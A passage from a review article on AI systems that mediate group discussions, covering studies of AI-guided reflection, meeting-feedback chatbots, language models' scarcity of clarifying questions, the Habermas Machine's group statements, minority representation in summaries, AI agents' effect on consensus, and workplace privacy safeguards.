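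Groups of four people will do the Lego task that Zhu and colleagues introduced, while TRACE tracks the conversation. Models trained with IPO, PPO and the frictional framework will intervene, and the group will hear each intervention and see it on a screen. Bradford plans to measure how fast each group finishes, whether the structure is right, and how participants find the experience. No results seem to be available yet.

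In an example from the task, one director sees a red block where another sees an orange one. The builder tries both, and the first director puts her head in her hands. Both directors are right, because they are describing different corners. An AI could save the group some time by asking which corner each of them means.

By then, though, the disagreement is in the open. A disagreement trigger would never fire in the Torch case, whereas an intervention every seven utterances might prompt a useful question by luck. The two rules will probably also produce different numbers of interventions. If the groups in one condition do better, the reason could be how often the AI spoke rather than when it spoke.

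### Reflecting before the discussion

An AI can talk to people before a discussion instead of interrupting it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised experiment with 1,173 people in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three American policies, such as police use of live facial recognition.

Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot. It asked them to set out their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. The researchers had told the chatbot to stay neutral. Others answered similar questions in writing on their own, and a third set watched an unrelated video. Everyone in a discussion group prepared the same way.

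The main outcome was discussion quality. A language model scored each relevant message on seven criteria, including how well the writer justified their claims, how respectfully they treated counterarguments, and whether they tried to build consensus. Effects are in Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Comparison | All groups | Groups with opposing views |
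|---|---|---|
| Chatbot against video | *d* = 0.31 | *d* = 0.38 |
| Chatbot against written reflection | *d* = 0.27 | *d* = 0.30 |

An effect of 0.31 means about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. Written reflection had no detectable effect on quality.

The benefit was largest where members disagreed, and the researchers found none in groups without opposing views. But only 88 groups had no opposing views, about 30 per condition, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit there.

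The same model, Gemma 4 31B, guided the reflection and scored the messages, so its scores may have been biased towards the kind of argument it had encouraged. Li and colleagues compared its scores with those of another Google model and with human ratings of 108 messages, and report good agreement. This reduces the concern, though scoring by a model from another company would have been more reassuring.

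The chatbot also led more people to reconsider their views before the discussion. During the preparation, 30% of its users moved at least one point on a seven-point scale of support for the policy, compared with 23% of those who wrote and 17% of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, average movement was about the same in all three conditions. So if a system recorded people's views before this kind of reflection, its record might be out of date by the time they met.

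Before the discussion, chatbot users also reported a better understanding of their opponents' reasons (*d* = 0.16 compared with the video), but the difference was no longer significant afterwards. Participants were rating their own understanding, which people judge poorly. A stronger test would have asked them to predict their opponents' answers.

### Carrying feedback between meetings

Reflection helps people prepare, but it doesn't pass on anything they are reluctant to say. Houtti, Zhou and colleagues built a chatbot called Emily to pass such things on (*Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams*, 2026). After a meeting, Emily privately asks each person how it went and drafts feedback for a colleague or for everyone. It sends the feedback only if the person approves, and leaves out their name.

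Just before the next meeting, Emily gives people their feedback and uses the induced hypocrisy procedure. Emily first gets someone to adopt a goal, such as leaving room for others to speak, and then asks them to recall a time when they didn't live up to it. The discomfort of the mismatch is supposed to change their behaviour.

In a laboratory study of 28 colleagues in seven groups, Emily made speaking times more balanced and improved the quality of the meetings. The colleagues' feedback may not have been what helped, because Emily always added its own suggestion to make sure everyone could take part, and setting a goal might have been enough.

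The researchers then tried Emily for several weeks with ten people at a small consulting firm. Participants again said they had become more inclusive, but they were sceptical of the feedback. They couldn't tell how credible it was without knowing who had sent it, and Emily's goals didn't always suit the meeting. For instance, equal speaking time makes little sense when everyone has come to hear one person's report. Participants were also wary of upsetting the team's hierarchy and relationships, so they used Emily mostly to reflect on their own behaviour.

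Anonymity causes part of this problem. If Priya tells Maya through Emily that the 14th is a bad date, Priya doesn't have to risk an argument, but Maya doesn't learn that the objection comes from the one person who has checked the calendar.

### Success, better talk and better understanding

It would be a mistake to add these results together as evidence that AI intervention "works", because the researchers measured different things.

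| Study | Who took part | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Córdova and colleagues | 138 groups of people | Whether all members chose the best candidate |
| Nath and colleagues | No groups | Automatic ratings of interventions |
| *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* | Simulated groups | Correct answers and size of the common ground |
| Li and colleagues | 391 groups of people | Quality of the talk |
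| Houtti and colleagues | Seven groups of people in a laboratory, ten people in a firm | Balance of speaking time, meeting quality and reported behaviour |

A group can do well on one of these outcomes and badly on another. Members may justify their claims and respect each other's arguments but still choose the wrong candidate. They may also choose the right one without learning why a colleague had doubts. In the simulated Weights Task, the groups that agreed on the most propositions in the ordinary condition also had the largest share of wrong ones.

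None of the studies in the table measured whether people understood their decision the same way. Kim and Shah's experiment with review suggestions measured this, but it was small. The lead and the engineer might still have meant different libraries by "learn Torch" even if an AI had helped them speak for equal lengths of time, treat each other with respect and agree unanimously.

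## How an AI mediator can misread or distort a group

A mediator steers, summarises or comments on a group's discussion. When an AI does this badly, its mistakes enter the conversation, and members may take them as a fair account of what the others think. Suppose an AI sums up the open-day meeting with "Everyone is happy with the 14th". Priya would then have to contradict a written summary as well as Maya if she wanted to object, and Maya would have more reason to believe that nobody minds.

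### Presuming agreement

Language models often carry on as if they had understood. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, using 300 written conversations in which one person was supporting, teaching or trying to persuade another. At each of that person's turns, the researchers gave a model the conversation so far and had it write the next message. They counted three grounding acts: clarifying questions, follow-up questions, and messages that only acknowledged the other person. On average, the models' messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act.

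These are the shares for the emotional support conversations. The last column is for a prompt that the researchers wrote to reduce the problem.

| Grounding act | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9% | 10.8% | 42.3% |
| Acknowledgement only | 12.9% | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Clarifying question | 3.1% | 0% | 1.2% |

Part of the gap is stylistic, since chatbots rarely reply with just "I see". The lack of clarifying questions matters more here, because "Which Torch?" is a clarifying question. With the prompt, GPT-3.5 asked more follow-up questions than people do, but it still asked few clarifying ones.

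Shaikh and colleagues partly blame preference training, in which a model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. Their evidence is mixed. In one open-weight model, this training cut follow-up questions from 20% of messages to 16% but raised acknowledgements from 12% to 19%. The model also became less likely to use each of the three acts where a human supporter had used it, though the margins of error are wide.

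*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), a later study of real chatbot logs, reports that models ask for clarification in 2% of turns and humans in 6%. But these humans are the chatbots' users. In separate conversations where a person played the assistant, that person also asked for clarification in only 2% of turns.

How often users had to correct the assistant or restate a request is better evidence of a problem. They did so in about 23% of their turns with a chatbot and 7% with a human assistant, although the tasks weren't the same. Trouble also tended to persist. In one set of logs, corrections and restatements made up 12% of opening turns but 30% of the turns right after another correction or restatement. A difficult request could explain both the first correction or restatement and the one that followed.

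The same study introduced a benchmark of 1,740 real requests, some of which call for a question before an answer. Models scored 23% on average, below the 33% expected from choosing at random. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and 2% when one was. The models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better. To improve the results, the researchers trained a small program to predict from a request whether trouble would follow and tell the model when to ask. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score to 54%. The benchmark contains only requests that programs of this kind had classified correctly, so the program would probably help less on other requests.

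People can't be relied on to compensate when a model doesn't ask clarifying questions. Poelitz and colleagues found that people and an AI both checked their understanding less when they couldn't see the same view of a task, though the researchers had expected them to check more. The AI often failed to clarify even when someone asked it to, and failed to update its assumptions after a correction.

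A fuller record does not solve the problem by itself either. In Chen and colleagues' tests of personal assistants, one assistant acted on 26% of the proposals that users had ignored. When the researchers also gave it a list of everything it had proposed, without saying which proposals users had accepted, it acted on 53% of them.

*Is That Clear?* (2026) suggests that answering a clarifying question may make users feel understood, so they check the AI's next response less carefully. A mediator could reduce this risk by saying what it took the answer to mean, such as "So the engineer will have the Lua code open on Monday," so that both people can correct it.

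### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

A mediator can also detect a disagreement and leave it out of the record. The best-studied system that writes on a group's behalf is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

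In groups of about five, each person privately writes a paragraph giving their opinion. One language model drafts many candidate statements for the group. A second, called a reward model, predicts how each member would rank the candidates, and the program combines these predicted rankings in a simulated election. Members then rank the leading statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The program produces revised statements by the same method, and the members vote again.

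Suppose the machine drafts three statements for the open day and predicts these rankings:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | The 14th | The 14th, if it suits families | Another date |
| Owen | The 14th, if it suits families | The 14th | Another date |
| Priya | Another date | The 14th, if it suits families | The 14th |

The conditional statement wins. It beats "the 14th" by two votes to one, because Owen and Priya both prefer it, and it beats "another date" by the same margin. If the first model had never drafted it, "the 14th" would have beaten "another date", and the group statement would have omitted Priya's objection, though she could still have raised it in her criticism.

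The drafting step therefore matters as much as the election. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the original machine had no special mechanism for varying the candidates beyond avoiding exact repeats.

### What the experiments found

In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator and wrote a statement to compete with the machine's. The others preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer on average, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. The human mediators had some training and the promise of a bonus, but they weren't professionals.

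Members' views also moved closer together. The majority's lead over the minority on an issue grew by about eight percentage points, but didn't change in groups whose members only read each other's opinions. However, views also seemed to converge when the human mediator's statement won, so the cause may be this kind of mediation rather than the AI.

To check whether the machine ignored minorities, Tessler and colleagues converted each text into numbers and placed it on a line from "disagree" to "agree". Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. The weight rose to 0.36 in the statements revised after members' criticisms. This is good evidence that the machine didn't simply side with the majority. But a statement's position on the line can't show whether it included a particular reason. A statement could sit at the right point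 between Maya and Priya without mentioning the school holidays.

High endorsement can also hide disagreement. Maya may endorse "the 14th, if it suits families" because she thinks the date suits them, while Priya endorses it because she knows the date doesn't. Choosing statements for their endorsement can favor wording that each member can read in their own way. Outside judges rated the machine's statements as clearer than the human mediators', which counts against this worry, but a statement can seem clear to an outsider even when two members interpret it differently. Asking members probe questions about the final statement would test this directly.

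### The critics and the replies

Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement such a machine generates. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus, so optimising for it may hinder the free communication he valued. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design narrows what counts as political and gives people a secondary role. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, extend the objection to the wider habit of looking for technical solutions to democratic problems. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, is milder in its criticism. It accepts the statistics but calls for AI to support the human relationships involved in deliberation.

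Tessler and colleagues anticipated some of this in 2024, arguing that people may endorse a statement because it came from a fair process, without agreeing with all of it. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues added that a statement can include the group's disagreements, and that it is only a proposal for people to revise or reject. They also reported that participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. They conceded that members who never talk to each other may miss out on trust and empathy, though writing privately may make them more candid.

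The replies show that a group statement can record disagreement, but they don't show that this machine does so reliably, since its training rewarded endorsement. Much of the dispute is about the purpose of deliberation, which preference ratings can't settle. A consensus statement may help a group act, but anyone who later wants to know what the members thought will also need their original opinions.

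### How well summaries preserve minority views

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examined whom AI summaries leave out when they are written without a simulated election. It collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes life. The writers said whether they considered their view a minority one. Every model's summaries represented these self-described minority views less well than the rest.

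Some gap is to be expected, because even a short summary that gave each view space in proportion to its support would say less about rare views. Relying on people's own judgement of whether they are in the minority is also risky, because under pluralistic ignorance many members of a majority would think they are in the minority. The order in which a model receives opinions shouldn't affect its summary at all, but *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that it does.

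AI statements can also preserve more variety of opinion than human-written ones. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) simulated Swiss lawmakers from their legislative records, had them deliberate through an AI mediator, and compared the resulting statements with real party press releases. Across twelve legislative projects and six parties, the AI statements generally covered more of the differences within a party, despite a strict length limit. However, the judges were simulated lawmakers, and press releases are an easy baseline to beat because parties write them to present a united front.

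One remedy is to select real opinions instead of writing a summary. A common standard for this is justified representation. If seven opinions are selected for 70 people, any ten people who share an opinion must include at least one who supports a selected opinion. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) points out that two very popular opinions might be enough to meet this standard, so the other five could be anything. It therefore proposes that each selected opinion represent about the same number of people and that the list avoid near-duplicates.

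Another option is to show the disagreement itself. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts the Habermas Machine with Pol.is, a platform where participants vote on statements and a program groups people who vote alike. This produces a map of who differs from whom. The map works best for views people can express as a vote, and it may miss their reasons.

Proportional methods work better for a town than for a meeting of three. If the open-day group gets one statement, Priya is a third of the group, so justified representation doesn't protect her. More importantly, counting supporters is the wrong way to weigh a fact. In Stasser and Titus's groups, one person often held the information that should have decided the matter. A meeting summary should therefore keep any unanswered factual objection, even if only one person raised it.

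### Changing the consensus it measures

An AI that takes part in a conversation may alter the agreement it is trying to detect. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had people and AI agents describe the same abstract shape over 40 rounds. In each round, randomly paired participants each wrote a description, then saw their partner's and a score for how similar the two were. The researchers varied the share of agents and measured how similar everyone's descriptions were at the end.

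| Share of AI agents | Similarity of final descriptions | Change from all-human group |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | |
| 12.5% | 0.75 | +8% |
| 33.3% | 0.53 | −23% |
| 50% | 0.59 | −15% |
| 75% | 0.73 | +4% |

A few agents seemed to help people settle on a description of their own. When agents made up a moderate share of the group, people and agents tended toward different descriptions. When most participants were agents, the group converged again, but on the agents' way of describing the shape. People had compared it to real objects, with words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the groups made up mostly of agents wrote about triangles and squares.

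The agents started with an advantage because they ran on the same model and wrote similar descriptions from the first round. In the early rounds, they also changed their wording less than people did. When agents made up one third of the group, they already supplied 61% of the words in the final shared vocabulary.

The exact thresholds deserve little weight. The 12.5% condition included only three agents. At 75%, more than half of all possible pairs are made up of two agents, so the agents' similarity to each other could produce much of the apparent recovery. The disruption also disappeared with a smaller model, which gave a similarity of 0.73 instead of 0.53 when agents made up one-third of the group.

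These agents were also equal participants in a naming game, and none of them had to give up a belief. A mediator speaks to everybody and may write the record. Even so, the experiment shows why shared wording is poor evidence of agreement once an AI has joined the conversation. If the AI calls the open day "a small community event" and everyone repeats the phrase, Maya may still expect 15 people and Owen 40.

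When the researchers told agents to adopt more of their partners' wording, the agents had less influence on the ideas in the final descriptions, and consensus didn't change significantly. An AI mediator could likewise keep to the members' own words. A safer check is to collect each person's private answer before the AI says anything, then ask again afterwards. If the answers converge, the cause may be genuine persuasion, but the group can at least see the change.

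### Strategic answers

People may also change what they tell a mediator because of what it has told them. Sinchaisri and Wang's mathematical model shows how this can happen even when everybody is rational and the AI passes on every message unchanged.

Two regional managers must each decide how far to expand or cut back. Each knows which direction suits their region (*X*, which is 1 or −1) and whether they personally favour a stronger or milder response than the firm does (*T*, also 1 or −1). The AI knows a forecast, *θ*, that determines how large the firm wants the change to be. A manager's preferred action is

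*d = (hθ + βT)X*

where *h* is the importance of the forecast and *β* is the strength of the personal preference. The firm would prefer *hθX*. The managers also lose something if their actions don't match, and *γ* is the weight they put on this. Each sends a report, reads the other's, and then acts.

A manager wants the other to move closer to *d*, but the other will go only part of the way. This creates a temptation to exaggerate. If the report leads the other manager to believe that the preferred action is *D̂*, the sender does best by making this quantity as small as possible:

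*[d − γD̂ / (1 + γ)]²*

The table shows the quantity for a manager who favours a mild response, with *h* = *β* = 1, *γ* = 0.2 and a region that should expand.

| Forecast | Mild manager's preferred action | Strong manager's preferred action | If the mild manager is honest | If the mild manager claims to be strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.007 | 0.063 |
| 1.3 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.063 | 0.007 |

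With the lower forecast, a manager does better by being honest, because exaggerating would pull the other manager much too far. Exaggerating becomes the better choice when *θ* is above (1 + *γ*)*β*/*h*, or 1.2 here, as it is with the higher forecast. The other manager then has no reason to believe claims about strength, so those reports stop being informative. Both managers can still report honestly whether their region should expand or cut back.

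Besides collecting reports before releasing the forecast, the firm can make the forecast less precise. If forecasts are equally likely to fall anywhere from 1.01 to 1.35, the firm does best when the AI gives the exact figure only if it is below about 1.1 or above about 1.3, and otherwise says only that it is within that range. When told only the range, the managers expect 1.2 on average, and the mild one no longer gains by exaggerating. But they then have to plan with a vaguer forecast.

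More honesty about preferences can hurt the firm. When *γ* is above about 0.41, managers who learn each other's preferences accommodate them too much, so the firm does better to share the forecast in full and hear only about local conditions. The policy that suits the firm can also leave the managers worse off than if they had talked directly without the forecast. If both managers must agree to use the assistant, the firm may have to blur the forecast over a wider range to get their consent.

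This is a theory without data, and a human mediator would face the same problem. The Habermas Machine is also open to strategic answers, because it treats stated opinions as sincere. Because it uses rankings, nobody gains by exaggerating how strongly they feel, but Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people who use it repeatedly may learn other ways to steer the result.

### Unequal errors across speakers

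A mediator that is accurate on average may still misread some members more than others. Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who communicate most naturally in non-standard English or another language. They cite two studies from 2024 that found dialect bias in language models. Neither study examined mediation, so the size of the effect on a group statement is unknown.

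Giving everyone one vote doesn't correct such errors if the AI predicts the votes. Suppose four members split evenly between two statements, and the reward model predicts all four votes correctly. If it predicts the fifth member's vote correctly 60% of the time, the statement preferred by only two members wins 40% of the time.

Indirect speakers may have a similar disadvantage. In Sarkar and colleagues' study of technical support chats, GPT-4o was better at finding friction when somebody explicitly asked for a repair. The study compared types of remark, not people, but anyone who usually objects by hinting would make more of the remarks that GPT-4o tended to miss.

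The Habermas Machine's training data under-represented people over 65. It performed about as well with a representative sample of 200 people, but that average could include poor results for a small group. To check, designers would need to compare its accuracy for different kinds of speaker. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people the machine's predictions about them so they can correct mistakes, and asking them for more detail when the machine is uncertain. Having everyone write privately stops a talkative member from taking up all the time, though it may favour people who write well.

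### Exposing what people chose not to say

Even when a mediator reads a group accurately, it can do harm by bringing out hidden dissent. Priya may be silent because she fears an argument, because she thinks the date is too minor to fight over, or because her objection would reveal something a colleague told her in confidence. Silence can also do harm, as it did for the directors of the struggling firms. The case for bringing out dissent is strongest when silence could seriously hurt people who aren't in the room, and much weaker when the group is choosing raffle prizes.

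Better detection may require intruding more on people's privacy. Private context helped Liu and colleagues' models so much that a designer might want access to people's emails and messages. An AI that asks more clarifying questions may also lead people to disclose sensitive information unintentionally, as Shaikh and colleagues note.

The first safeguard is consent, which is hard to give freely at work. In Sinchaisri and Wang's model, workers decide whether to accept the assistant before they learn their own private information, and if they refuse, they just talk directly. But in an office, someone who refuses may look as if they have something to hide. One solution is to switch the system off for the whole meeting if anyone declines, without revealing who did.

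The second safeguard is to show the same results to everyone who answers. If only the manager sees them, the system becomes a way to monitor staff. But equal access doesn't guarantee anonymity, and even in a larger group the content of an objection may identify who raised it. The system could show each person their own result first and ask whether to share it.

Third, employers should not use the results in appraisals, promotions or dismissals. Many flags will be wrong where misunderstandings are rare, so people could get a reputation for dissent they never felt. The rule also makes answers more useful, because people who expect their answers to affect their careers have a reason to give safe ones. It is hard to enforce because a manager can't forget an answer. Storing answers without names and deleting them once the group has resolved the issue would protect people better than a promise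 not to misuse them.

The system can often raise an issue without exposing anyone. If it asks the whole group to check whether the 14th falls in the school holidays, Maya finds out before she books the hall, without having to learn that Priya already knew.
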